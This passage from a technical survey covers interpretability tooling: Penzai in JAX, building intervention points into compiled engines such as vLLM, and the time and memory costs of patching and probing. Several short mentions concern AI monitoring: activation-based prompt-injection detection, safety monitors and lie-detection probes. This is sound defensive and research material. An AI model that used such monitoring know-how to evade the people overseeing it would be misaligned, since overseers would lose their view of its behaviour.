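Penzai's greatest advantage is that the researcher can see the intervention. PyTorch's printout of a model doesn't list its hooks, so a hook on the wrong layer looks the same as one on the right layer. The patched toy model, with its formatting simplified, prints as

```
Residual(Sequential([
    Multiply(2), Add(1), Elementwise(relu), Patch(5), Multiply(3)]))
```

and a misplaced `Patch` would be in plain view. Penzai's companion, Treescope, makes this practical for models with thousands of components. It is an interactive printer for notebooks in which the researcher can fold and unfold parts of the model and see small pictures of the arrays. A button beside each part copies the path to it, ready to paste into `pz.select`. Treescope also displays PyTorch, Flax and Equinox models (Equinox is another JAX library), so it is useful even to people who never touch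 Penzai. The printout has a limit, though. It shows where a custom layer is and what data it holds, but not the Python code inside it.

As with `plant`, nothing needs to be cleaned up afterwards. The same editing tools are also useful outside interpretability. Replacing each `Attention` with `KVCachingAttention` speeds up text generation, and replacing linear layers with low-rank adapters prepares a model for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Johnson reports that these changes can be combined with interventions, whereas TransformerLens did not support efficient sampling at the time.

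### Rewriting, recompiling and upkeep

This approach works only if someone has rewritten the model in Penzai's form. Penzai can load weights for Gemma, Llama, Mistral and the GPT-NeoX family, which includes Pythia. For any other architecture, someone must write a new implementation and check that it matches the original. The same work led TransformerLens to wrap existing models instead.

Johnson replies that combinators make the rewriting short. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel and Llama runs them one after the other, but in Penzai the two differ only in how they arrange shared parts. `pz.select` also works on any JAX pytree, so it can edit an Equinox model without converting it. But it can reach only what is in the tree, so if `x + 3 * h` is computed inside a Python method, there is nowhere to insert a layer between `h` and the sum. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for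 standard transformers but weak for a laboratory whose architecture changes every few months.

Edits that change the tree's structure, such as moving the patch to another layer, also force JAX to recompile. Changing `Patch(5.0)` to `Patch(0.0)` only changes a number in the tree, so JAX can reuse the compiled function as long as the model is one of its arguments. The knockout experiment avoids recompiling by putting a mask at every layer from the start, so one compiled program can test any combination of heads.

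Maintenance is a more serious worry. Penzai is not an officially supported Google product, according to its package page, where the newest version in November 2026 was still 0.2.5. That release dates from 8 April 2025 and fixed a single broken test (SourceForge, 2025). Like Oryx, Penzai may therefore need an older version of JAX.

The alternatives in JAX look even less settled. IRTK, which passes an object holding the hooks through an immutable Equinox model, is at version 0.1.0 and is, by its own description, "initially vibe-coded by Opus". XLens, which offers TransformerLens-style hooked modules, carries a warning that some features may not work yet.

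## The case for building intervention points into the compiled inference engine

Penzai's knockout experiment compiles only once because it uses masks whose values can be changed afterward. The same kind of mask also works in an inference engine like vLLM, where masks are needed more than in JAX because ordinary hooks do not run when the engine replays a CUDA graph.

### What happens to a hook in a recorded graph

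Suppose an engine serves the toy model, and a researcher uses a hook on the neuron to add 4 to h. If the hook is attached when the engine records its graph, Python runs it once and the addition becomes part of the recording. Every later replay adds 4, for every user, even after the researcher removes the hook. If the researcher attaches the hook after the recording, it has no effect, because a replay never calls `self.neuron(x)`.

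*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) compares a Python counter with a counter stored on the GPU during a run of six requests through 28 layers. The Python counter rose by 168, one call per layer for each prompt, while the GPU counter rose by 43,176. The Python counter missed the other 43,008 calls, which happened while the engine was replaying graphs to generate text.

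The counter registered the prompts because engines often treat prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt at once, differently from decode, when it generates one token at a time. *CoRun* (2026) explains that decode suits CUDA graphs because each request contributes a single token, while prompt lengths vary too much for an engine to record a graph for each. A steering hook can therefore work on the prompt and then do nothing for the whole answer. Hooks may stop working on the prompt too, since LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes full graphs for prefill.

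Fixed addresses cause a second problem. When a patching hook returns `cache["h"]`, the graph records the tensor's address, not its name in Python. If the researcher later assigns a new tensor to `cache["h"]`, the graph still reads the old address, even if PyTorch has reused that memory for other data.

### One operation, recorded once

Only the values stored in tensors may change between replays, as *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) notes, so a developer can record one general operation at the site and keep its settings in buffers, which are tensors that stay at the same address:

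h ← h + mask × delta

In PyTorch, without the usual warm-up run, the toy model becomes:

```
x, mask, delta = [torch.zeros(1, device="cuda") for _ in range(3)]

graph = torch.cuda.CUDAGraph()
with torch.cuda.graph(graph):
    h = torch.relu(2 * x + 1)
    h = h + mask * delta
    y = x + 3 * h

x.fill_(2.0); delta.fill_(4.0)
graph.replay()      # mask is 0: h = 5, y = 17

mask.fill_(1.0)
graph.replay()      # mask is 1: h = 9, y = 29

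x.fill_(0.0)
graph.replay()      # mask is 1: h = 5, y = 15
```

The three replays run the same kernels. The first leaves the clean run unchanged, the second steers it, and the third has the same effect on the corrupted run as the patch. `fill_` works because it writes into the mask's existing memory, whereas `mask = torch.ones(1, device="cuda")` would create a tensor at a new address, which the graph would never read.

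Because this operation only adds, it can patch h only if the researcher already knows what h will be. The third replay gives 15 because h was going to be 1 and 1 + 4 is 5. A slightly more general operation, h ← keep × h + delta, removes that condition:

| Intervention | keep | delta | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | clean run: 17 |
| Steering | 1 | 4 | clean run: 29 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | clean run: 2 |
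| Patching | 0 | 5 | corrupted run: 15 |

Caching works in the opposite direction. The graph copies h into another fixed buffer, and Python reads the buffer after the replay.

### Which rows belong to which request

An engine usually runs many requests at once, stacking their tokens into one array with a row for each token. Requests start and finish at different times, so the engine assembles a new batch for every forward pass. An intervention meant for one user has to be applied to that user's rows, wherever they are in each batch.

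Suppose request A is a new prompt of three tokens with x = 0, and its owner wants to add 4 to h. Requests B and C are already generating text, each with one token at x = 2, and want no intervention. In the next step A has finished its prompt and also contributes one token:

| Step | Rows | x | mask | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A B C | 0 0 0 2 2 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 15 15 15 17 17 |
| 2 | A B C | 0 2 2 | 1 0 0 | 15 17 17 |
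| 2, with the mask from step 1 | A B C | 0 2 2 | 1 1 1 | 15 29 29 |

In the last row the program has steered two users who never asked for it. The mask therefore has to change before every replay. vLLM already keeps a list of where each request's rows begin, here [0, 3, 4, 5] for step 1, and ordinary Python can use it to fill the buffers:

```
mask.zero_()
for i, request in enumerate(batch):
    rows = slice(starts[i], starts[i + 1])
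    if request.steered:
        mask[rows] = 1
        delta[rows] = request.delta
graph.replay()
```

Engines also pad their batches. In *CoRun*'s example, 31 tokens run in a graph recorded for 32, so the buffers need room for 32.

When there are several interventions, the program also has to track which requests use which ones. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), a system built into vLLM, does this with a table that has one bit for each pair of request and intervention. The runtime fills in the table before every forward pass. Each intervention's kernel reads its own bits and acts only on the rows they allow, so the graph stays the same.

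Engines have done similar bookkeeping for some time to serve LoRA adapters, which are small trained corrections to a model's weight matrices. Different users can have different adapters, so the engine must match adapters to rows. *LoRazor* (2026) also handles kernel launches whose size should depend on the batch, which buffers alone can't do. For a batch of 256 rows, it records separate graphs for up to 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 rows per adapter. If the adapter with the most rows has 40 in a step, the engine replays the graph for up to 64.

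### PreFT and its mask outside the compiled code

Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, wanted to serve hundreds of personalised versions of one model. Their adapters include ReFT, which edits activations instead of weights, so in effect it is a trained steering method. The variant they found most effective adds a correction to the residual stream after each layer:

h ← h + Bᵀ(Ah + b)

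Here A and B are trained matrices with r rows each, b is a list of r trained numbers, and r is much smaller than the length of h. If h were a single number, A = 0, B = 1 and b = 4 would add 4 to h, which steers it, while A = −1, B = 1 and b = 5 would replace h with 5. When h is a vector, the formula can steer or replace it along at most r directions.

PreFT (prefill-only finetuning) applies its adapter to the prompt but not to the generated tokens. Its developers modified vLLM so that each layer runs as usual and then adds the correction. They made three choices to keep this compatible with `torch.compile` and CUDA graphs.

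The first decision was to write the correction as ordinary tensor operations inside the layer's `forward` method instead of as a custom operator, which the compiler calls without analyzing its code. A custom operator forced the compiler to split the graph, and the split added more overhead than the operator saved.

The second choice concerned the mask that separates prompt tokens from generated ones. Each of vLLM's attention implementations represents the information needed for the mask differently, so computing it inside the compiled layer would require Python branches. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues instead compute the mask before the forward pass, from the same list of starting rows as in the example above, and write it into a fixed buffer in each layer. The compiled code only reads the buffer. This also works when vLLM processes a long prompt in several chunks. If a batch contains only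 generated tokens, the program skips the mask computation.

Third, the adapter's weights stay at fixed addresses. In reinforcement learning, the engine generates answers, a separate program uses them to update the adapter, and the engine then runs the new version in the next round. PreFT copies the new weights over the old ones, so the next replay uses them. Some adapters also need a matrix that is slow to compute from the weights. PreFT computes it outside the graph, stores it in a buffer, and recomputes it whenever the weights change.

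In a benchmark with 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, split over four H100 GPUs, prefill-only ReFT processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's existing LoRA support. The adapters had random weights because the test measured only speed. Much of the gain comes from intervening only on prompt tokens. Prefill makes full use of the GPU's arithmetic units, but decode spends most of its time waiting for memory, and loading a different adapter for each request lengthens the wait. The benchmark is good evidence that a vLLM server can apply hundreds of different interventions to prompts efficiently. It is weaker evidence about steering every token of an answer, which many steering experiments require.

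PreFT supports only the Llama and Qwen2 model families, and only on a single machine. Its developers have not tested it with speculative decoding, in which the engine drafts several tokens using little compute and then checks them with the full model.

### vLLM Hook before and after the change

IBM's vLLM Hook, a plug-in for reading and changing activations in vLLM, went through both designs within a year. A configuration file controls the plug-in. For steering, the file sets the method, strength, layers and vector, and an individual request can override these settings.

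Version 0 replaced part of vLLM with its own code, which attached PyTorch hooks when the model loaded. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown from saving every layer's hidden states (the residual stream) in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. With one request arriving per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. Each later token took five to eight times as long as in plain vLLM. Every hook held up inference while it copied its tensor to the CPU, and the engine could not replay its CUDA graphs. Saving every layer is a demanding test, and IBM's *vLLM Hook* page recommends saving only the last token when that is enough.

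Version 1 puts the operations inside the graphs by default. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) describes three components, one that saves hidden states, one that saves attention queries and keys, and one that steers the model. To save these values, the plug-in sets aside a fixed buffer for each layer before the engine records its graphs. It also wraps two of vLLM's functions. The first prepares the inputs before each forward pass, and the plug-in uses this step to record which layers to save for each request. The second runs the model, and the plug-in then collects the contents of the buffers.

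One use is detecting prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. The plug-in saves the queries and keys of selected attention heads. A separate program then computes how much those heads attended to the original instruction, and a low score suggests an attack. Fast attention kernels never store the attention weights, but the queries and keys are enough to recompute them for a few heads.

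Ko and colleagues call the decoding slowdown small but give no figure. The design change is still informative because the project tried eager hooks first and then moved away from them. It kept the hooks as an option for when vLLM runs without graphs, so developers can still try out ideas in ordinary Python.

### DMI-Lib and the route out of the GPU

Writing to an activation takes a few numbers that are already on the GPU. Reading many activations is harder because the data have to leave the GPU. In a model whose vectors hold 4,096 two-byte numbers, reading 224 sites produces about 1.8 MB per token, or 3.7 GB for a 2,000-token prompt. If the model pauses while each tensor travels to the CPU, it loses most of its speed.

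DMI-Lib, the system that Yu and colleagues built, separates the copying from the model's own work. A developer inserts a `HookPoint` module wherever a value is of interest, much as in TransformerLens. Instead of calling Python code, the module launches a custom GPU operator, which the engine can record in its graph. A value then takes this route:

1. The operator copies the tensor into a ring buffer on the GPU, a fixed block of memory that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start.
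2. It writes a short note with the tensor's position and length to a second ring buffer, which the CPU can read cheaply.
3. A background thread on the CPU watches for these notes and fetches the tensors in batches while the model continues.
4. Other threads attach the labels, separate the rows by request, and save the result in a database.

DMI-Lib handles the labels separately from the data. Before each forward pass, vLLM has already determined which hook points will run and which rows belong to which request, so DMI-Lib puts this information in a queue on the CPU. For step 1 of the batching example, the entry would assign rows 0 to 2 to A, row 3 to B and row 4 to C. The GPU copies unlabelled bytes in a fixed order, and the CPU later matches them with the queue.

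DMI-Lib relies on a custom operator, an approach PreFT's developers rejected. The two choices are compatible because the operations differ. PreFT's correction is a small calculation that the compiler can merge with neighbouring operations, and a custom operator would prevent this. DMI-Lib needs the whole tensor in memory anyway, so it loses less when a custom operator prevents merging.

Yu and colleagues ran most of their offline tests on one H100 GPU, with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B in Hugging Face's library. Each test processed 500 conversations from two public datasets, and every method had to deliver the activations to the CPU's memory. They took the step-by-step measurements on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

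| Test | Slowdown with DMI-Lib | Slowdown with the fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|
| One site per layer, plus two at the end | 1.0–3.3%, average 1.9% | 29.1% on average, a rewritten Hugging Face generation loop |
| Seven sites per layer | 0.4–6.8%, average 3.6% | 46.9% on average, PyTorch hooks |
| One prefill step | 1.36% | 106.2%, Hugging Face's built-in output |
| One decode step | 5.05% | 11.3%, Hugging Face's built-in output |

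When Yu and colleagues removed the ring buffers and returned to Python callbacks, the slowdown for a decode step rose from 5.05 to 63.67 per cent. Slow copying caused a small part of the increase, but almost all of it came from the model's own computation, which could no longer use CUDA graphs.

In another test, run in vLLM with requests arriving at random, DMI-Lib saved the hidden states of every layer and added less than 10 per cent to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a token took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 7.0.

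These results hold only while the connection between GPU and CPU can keep up. With all 325 hook points active during prefill, including full attention patterns, the slowdown was 575 to 726 per cent, not far below the 807 per cent of PyTorch hooks. A larger ring buffer only delayed the problem. DMI-Lib therefore lets the operator choose between saving everything, which slows the model down, and skipping some requests, which cut the slowdown from 692 to 55.8 per cent in one overloaded test. To skip requests, the CPU writes a list of the rows to keep to a fixed place in memory, and the recorded copy operator reads the list on each replay.

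DMI-Lib only reads activations. Its repository describes the software as a research preview and lists steering on the roadmap. Someone could use it now to cache activations from millions of tokens, but would need one of the other systems for patching.

### The program that users get

The main advantage of these designs is that researchers can study the program that produces users' answers while it runs at nearly its normal speed. A hook on a Hugging Face model acts on a different implementation, with different kernels and batching. Most findings from that implementation should carry over to the deployed one, but a researcher using it to test whether a steering vector makes a deployed model safer would have to assume that they do.

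Some work is also impractical without this speed. A safety monitor that reads activations has to run on every request, and few companies would accept answers that take five times as long. An experiment on long reasoning may have to generate thousands of tokens for each combination of prompt and steering strength, and test many of both.

OrigaMI gives the clearest evidence that one engine can combine speed with varied interventions. Blum and colleagues tested nine methods, including steering, probes and changes to the routing between experts, on models from 8 to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.84 per cent on average. When none of the installed methods was steering, the output matched that of ordinary vLLM token for token. An operator can also switch an intervention off completely by having OrigaMI disable its kernels in the recorded graph, which takes microseconds, whereas an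 operation with a mask of 0 still performs a multiplication and an addition.

### Sites that nobody planned

However, a researcher can use only the sites and operations that the developer planned. In the recorded toy model above, the researcher can change h but not 2x + 1, which has no buffer. The researcher also can't pass h to a second model and use its answer, or stop in a debugger when h exceeds 4.

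Developers can reduce this problem by including many intervention points in advance. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods and found that eight types of site within a layer were enough for all of them. Interventions can also be conditional if the GPU evaluates the condition. In the toy model, computing `mask = (h > 4)` inside the graph would steer only the clean run, with no Python `if`. OrigaMI supports conditions across layers. In one example, a kernel compares the activation at layer 12 with a chosen direction and stores the result, which determines whether kernels at layers 15 to 23 add a vector that makes the model refuse.

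The survey's selection of methods makes the design look somewhat better than it is. The 20 methods are steering methods, probes, methods that read attention scores, and a sparse autoencoder, all of which suit a deployed model. None is mainly a way to patch activations from one run into another to find the site responsible for a behavior, which is where much interpretability research begins.

Adding an intervention site takes little time once someone has written the code. It requires restarting vLLM, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B, mostly to record the graphs again. A restart is a nuisance in an interactive session and interrupts every user on a public server, but it is tolerable on a researcher's own copy. Engines can also pause between pieces of a graph to run Python. EasySteer, another steering tool for vLLM, does this for complicated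 interventions, and Blum and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 39 per cent.

vLLM Hook's recommended workflow accepts the limitation. Researchers first find the important heads or layers outside vLLM, then list them in the configuration file and run the result in the engine. This seems the right division of labour. An engine is a poor place to look for a site, but a good place to test one on a large scale.

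### Engines that keep changing

Maintenance is the harder problem. The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* list 594 commits from 277 contributors. That release also switched all models by default to a rewritten model runner, the part of vLLM that prepares and executes each forward pass. vLLM Hook v1 requires the new runner, so it does not work for the few models and features that still depend on the old one. Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on vLLM 0.17.0, an earlier version. PreFT is a separate copy of vLLM that someone has to update by hand.

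The underlying method is much more stable than the code. CUDA graphs require fixed addresses in any engine. The documentation for another engine, xLLM's *graph mode design*, likewise calls for writing changing inputs into permanent buffers before each replay. A team moving its interventions to a new engine can therefore keep the method and rewrite the code that connects it to the engine.

Plug-ins can also limit how much of the engine they modify. vLLM Hook v1 uses an extension setting that vLLM provides, and DMI-Lib extends vLLM's worker class without editing the engine's source. The benefit is limited because vLLM Hook still wraps internal functions that a later release could rename.

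Intervention points would last longest if the engine's own developers maintained them. vLLM's developers have begun to do this for reading activations. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM can now save hidden states from selected layers to files, using code built for speculative decoding. If it also provided a tested buffer for writing activations at each layer and handled the bookkeeping for requests, most steering and patching would no longer depend on plug-ins. Until then, a group that builds on an engine should pin the engine's version and expect to spend time on every upgrade.

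## What interventions cost in time and memory

A compiled program repays that upkeep only if the researcher runs it often enough. An eager model starts work at once, while a compiled one first spends a fixed time C on compilation. If each run then takes t_eager or t_compiled seconds, N runs take

```
eager:      N × t_eager
compiled:   C + N × t_compiled
```

and compiling saves time overall once

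N > C / (t_eager − t_compiled)

Suppose, for illustration, that compilation takes 60 seconds, an eager run takes 0.30 seconds and a compiled run takes 0.10 seconds. Each compiled run saves 0.20 seconds, so the two methods take the same total time after 60 / 0.20 = 300 runs.

The eager figure is realistic. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of how language models answer physics questions, measured 0.343 seconds per forward pass for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.403 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, both in TransformerLens. The other two figures vary much more. If compilation reduced a run only to 0.25 seconds, the break-even point would be 1,200 runs. Compile times also grow with the model and the software around it. Liu and colleagues found that when vLLM starts Qwen3-14B on two GPUs, it takes 8 seconds just to load code that `torch.compile` has already compiled and saved. Recording the CUDA graphs adds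 tens of seconds to minutes, and a 235-billion-parameter model took 10 minutes to initialise. With C at 600 seconds and a saving of 0.2 seconds per run, breaking even would take 3,000 runs.

Liu and colleagues cut those 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds by saving the recorded graphs to disk and restoring them at the next start. This helps researchers who run the same instrumented model every day, but it helps less during exploration. A new intervention site adds kernels to the graph, so the researcher has to record and save it again.

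The formula also assumes that the researcher compiles only once. In *Timing model modules*, a post on PyTorch's forum, a user attached hooks that recorded when each module started and finished, then compiled the model. The compiler hit its recompilation limit several times, and the compiled model ran slower than the eager one, although it was normally faster without the hooks. This probably happened because one hook stored a new clock reading on the module at every call. PyTorch can build a plain Python number into the compiled program, and it then has to recompile when the number changes.

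### A sweep over 1,024 attention heads

Because every patch needs its own forward pass, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, the runs add up quickly. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads to patch, and with the same illustrative figures the sweep takes:

| Method | Compilation | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | none | 1,024 × 0.30 s | 5.1 minutes |
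| One compiled program per head | 1,024 × 60 s | 1,024 × 0.10 s | 17.1 hours |
| One compiled program, with the head as an array argument | 60 s | 1,024 × 0.10 s | 2.7 minutes |

The 17 hours are an easy mistake to make in JAX. Writing `if i == layer` in the model only works if `layer` is static, and JAX then recompiles for each new value. The fast version turns the choice into arithmetic:

```
@jax.jit
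def patched_run(tokens, clean, layer, head):
    r = embed(tokens)
    for i in range(32):
        z = attention_heads(i, r)        # axes: head, token, number
        hit = (layer == i) & (jnp.arange(32) == head)
        z = jnp.where(hit[:, None, None], clean[i], z)
        r = finish_layer(i, r, z)
    return logit_difference(r)
```

The Python loop runs during tracing, so the compiled program contains 32 copies of the comparison. If `layer` is 5 and `head` is 3, `hit` is true for one head in one layer, and the other 1,023 heads keep their own values. The program does a little unnecessary selection in the other 31 layers. It also needs the clean values of every head, about 0.26 MB per token for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

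For a single pair of prompts, compiling the sweep as one program saves less than two and a half minutes over eager code with hooks, while compiling it as 1,024 separate programs is 200 times slower than hooks. Over 100 pairs, the single program takes 2.9 hours, the eager sweep 8.5, and the separate programs 19.9. The separate programs match eager code only at 300 pairs, because each one has to run enough times to make up for its own compilation time.

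*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects instruction following, ran a sweep of this size. It used ordinary PyTorch hooks to patch the attention, MLP and residual stream of every layer in four models. For each patch, the model generated a full answer of up to 4,096 tokens. On one A100-class GPU, the sweep took from a few hours for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to roughly a day for larger ones. That is acceptable for an experiment that runs once, but a bug in the patching code would mean running it for another day.

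A patch in layer 20 cannot affect the layers before it, so the researcher can save the corrupted run's residual stream and start from layer 20. Over the whole sweep, this removes almost half of the computation and cuts the eager time to about 2.6 minutes, about the same as the compiled program's. This method suits eager code better because in JAX each starting layer would normally need a separate program, unless the model runs its layers as a compiled loop.

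### Running many patches at once

The 1,024 runs don't have to happen one after another. `jax.vmap` can turn `patched_run` into a function that performs 32 of them together:

```
layers = jnp.arange(1024) // 32
heads = jnp.arange(1024) % 32
many = jax.jit(jax.vmap(patched_run, in_axes=(None, None, 0, 0)))

scores = []
for k in range(0, 1024, 32):
    scores.append(many(tokens, clean, layers[k:k+32], heads[k:k+32]))
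```

The `in_axes` setting has one entry per argument. If the entry is 0, JAX takes a different element of that argument for each run. If it is `None`, JAX uses the same value for every run, so the 32 runs share one prompt, one set of clean activations and one copy of the weights. The alternative is to add the extra axis to every operation by hand, which JAX's *Automatic vectorization* calls messy and error-prone for complex functions.

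Batching helps most with short prompts, because the GPU then spends most of a forward pass reading weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-3.1-8B has about 16 GB of weights, and an H100 needs roughly 5 milliseconds to read them at its peak rate. The arithmetic for a 20-token prompt takes about 0.3 milliseconds at peak speed. Real programs are slower than these peaks, but the ratio suggests that around 15 patched runs could share one reading of the weights with little extra time. Beyond about 300 tokens in total, whether in one prompt or several, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and each additional run adds its full share of time.

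Memory use grows with the number of simultaneous runs, since each needs its own activations. It also depends heavily on what the function returns. Llama-3.1-8B scores about 128,000 possible next tokens at each position, so the logits for a 200-token prompt take about 100 MB at four bytes each. Returning them for all 1,024 runs at once would take 105 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU holds. `patched_run` avoids this by returning one number per run, provided that it computes logits only at the position it needs. The compiler can reuse the memory for a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has finished with them, unless the function returns those activations or computes gradients through them.

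A researcher can also do this in eager PyTorch by repeating the prompt 32 times and writing a hook that patches head 0 in the first row, head 1 in the second, and so on. With `vmap`, the researcher mainly avoids writing the batched version by hand and the risk of mixing up the rows.

Caching reaches memory limits sooner than patching. Saving the residual stream once per layer takes 0.26 MB per token in Llama-3.1-8B, or 52 MB for a 200-token prompt, so the saved streams of about 300 prompts take up as much space as the model itself. *Confidence Without Cause* estimates that storing every activation in its two main models would take up to 1.57 TB, so it extracted activations one site at a time. When the researcher already knows what to compute, it is usually better to reduce the data before saving it, for instance to a probe's score.

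### Prompts of different lengths

JAX needs every array's shape at compile time, so a dataset whose prompts have 100 different lengths triggers 100 compilations, which take 100 minutes at 60 seconds each. Google lists accidental recompilation as one of the two ways JAX users lose the most time. When the length first changes, `torch.compile` instead tries to compile a version that accepts any length.

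JAX users usually pad each prompt with dummy tokens up to one of a few fixed lengths, such as 64, 128, 256 and 512, and mask the dummies so that attention ignores them. Four lengths require four compilations, which take four minutes in total. The model also has to process the padding, which makes up 45 per cent of the positions when a 70-token prompt is padded to 128. If prompt lengths are spread evenly between one fixed length and the next, padding makes up a quarter of the positions on average, so the model processes a third more tokens than the prompts contain.

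Using more fixed lengths reduces padding but increases compile time. Adding 96, 192 and 384 to the list adds 180 seconds of compilation and shortens the average padded prompt by an eighth. If run time is proportional to length, that saves 0.0125 seconds of a 0.10-second run, so it takes 14,400 runs to make up the extra compile time. Most studies could stay with the shorter list. Padding hardly matters for very short prompts, because reading the weights takes the same time for 20 tokens as for 64.

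Eager code isn't compiled, so it can run each prompt at its own length. It still needs padding when it batches prompts of different lengths. Inference engines avoid most of this padding by laying all requests' tokens end to end in one array.

### The vLLM-Lens benchmark

The calculations so far compare two versions of the same model, but researchers usually choose between whole software packages. The widest speed comparison of packages comes from the article *vLLM-Lens*, named after a plug-in that Alan Cooney developed to read and steer the residual stream while vLLM generates text. In a request, users can ask for the activations of certain layers or supply a steering vector. When vLLM splits each layer over several GPUs, every GPU ends up with an identical copy of the residual stream, so the plug-in steers on all of them but saves activations from only one.

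The test used Meta's OPT-30B on one GPU to generate 1,000 completions for prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. Each tool had to save the activations of every token at one layer of the residual stream. The developers used default settings except for the batch size in tools built on Hugging Face's library. vLLM sets its own batch size as it runs, but those tools don't, so the developers started them at 512 prompts and halved the batch until the run fitted in memory.

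The article gives its results relative to vLLM-Lens. It also states that vLLM-Lens was about 20 per cent slower than plain vLLM with no activations saved. Read as 1.2 times the running time, that puts all the tools on one scale:

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens | Time relative to plain vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vLLM, saving nothing | about 0.83 | 1 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 | about 1.2 |
| Hugging Face Transformers with hooks | 8.1 | about 9.7 |
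| nnsight 0.6.3, running in vLLM | 10.6 | about 12.7 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 | about 54 |

The figure for nnsight was nearly obsolete when it appeared, because a faster version was already in development. In the developers' provisional tests, that version was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower with the model split over four GPUs. nnsight has since reached version 0.8.4, and NDIF's package page for it lists vLLM support but gives no timings. The factor of 10.6 is therefore no longer a useful guide for choosing between the two, and it would be better to time both on the model to be used.

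A second test ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5, at 8-bit precision | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

The larger models ran on four or five machines, with the layers divided between machines and each layer split across a machine's four GPUs. Kimi-K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma and took just over twice as long on eight times as many GPUs, using 71 minutes of GPU time compared with Gemma's 4. Probing a trillion-parameter model is therefore practical for a group with 16 H100s. The article doesn't give times for the same models without probes, so we can't tell how much time the probes added.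 The developers also couldn't compare their timings with nnsight's vLLM version, because it ran out of memory on several machines even with small models and a little over 100 samples.

The developers note that they ran every benchmark on Isambard, the cluster on which they had tuned vLLM-Lens, which may have favoured it, and that they didn't test nnsight's remote execution. However, they expect the benchmark to understate the plug-in's advantage in realistic audits, where one batch can mix steered, probed and ordinary requests. The plug-in also does much less than the tools it outperformed. It works only on the residual stream, and other sites require changes to its source code.

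### The engine and the intervention

Nearly all of the 8.1 ratio comes from the engine rather than from hooks. Hugging Face's library took about 9.7 times as long as plain vLLM, and the article separately reports that the library is around ten times slower than vLLM in general. vLLM has faster kernels, uses memory better and fills a batch with new requests as old ones finish. A researcher who moves from Hugging Face to vLLM gains that speed whether or not they intervene.

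nnsight 0.6.3 also ran inside vLLM. Its extra time came from how it handled the data and from the batching that the developers had to add to keep it from running out of memory, rather than from a different engine. Most of that was evidently fixable, since the next version removed the gap on one GPU.

TransformerLens was 5.5 times slower than plain Hugging Face code, although both run eager PyTorch with hooks. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. OPT-30B's weights alone take about 60 GB, and Poupart found that TransformerLens needs extra memory at setup to convert a model to its own format, an amount that scales poorly with model size. Less free memory means smaller batches. In the nnsight team's patching benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B, which used equal batch sizes, TransformerLens ran about as fast as the other tools. The factor of 44.8 therefore applies to saving activations from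 a large model that barely fits on the GPU, and is a poor guide to the speed of patching a small one.

The intervention itself accounts only for the 20 per cent gap between vLLM-Lens and plain vLLM when saving one layer. The article doesn't separate the time spent copying data from any loss of the speed gained by compilation. That loss can be large, as in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), whose vLLM example has to switch CUDA graphs off altogether for its hook to run. Saving more sites also increases the overhead. Yu and colleagues saved seven sites per layer in Hugging Face's library and measured a slowdown of 54.1 to 71.2 per cent for nnsight, somewhat more than for plain hooks and far more than for their own DMI-Lib.

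For probes, Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, gives a simple formula. Undercurrent is a library that runs probes while a model generates text, and if a probe reads m activations per token, the time it adds to each token is roughly

m × (t_copy + t_probe)

where t_copy is the time to copy one activation to the CPU and t_probe the time to run the probe on it. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula. On a laptop processor, a small neural network used as a probe took about 160 microseconds per activation, so eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds per token. That was 2.7 per cent of the 47 milliseconds that GPT-2 needed for a token on the same laptop. On an H100, where Llama-3.1-8B can produce a token in about 7 milliseconds, the same 1.28 milliseconds would be 18 per cent. Fast engines make the model's part of the work shorter, so the intervention takes up a larger share of what is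 left.

A slow probe can reduce generation speed far more if the model has to wait for it. Khatri found that generation lost 53 per cent of its speed with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. Letting the probe skip activations when it fell behind kept generation at full speed, but the probe missed about half the activations.

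### Workloads that favour eager code

Eager code normally finishes first when each program is run fewer than a few hundred times. Researchers can often stay below that number by patching only the heads that gradient estimates rank highest, such as the top 50 of 1,024. With the illustrative figures, those 50 runs take 15 seconds in eager code and 65 seconds with compilation. Eager code also does well when each run changes the structure of the experiment or is one forward pass over a long prompt. A long prompt keeps the GPU busy with large matrix multiplications that compilation can't speed up much, so t_eager and t_compiled are closer and the break-even number of runs is higher.

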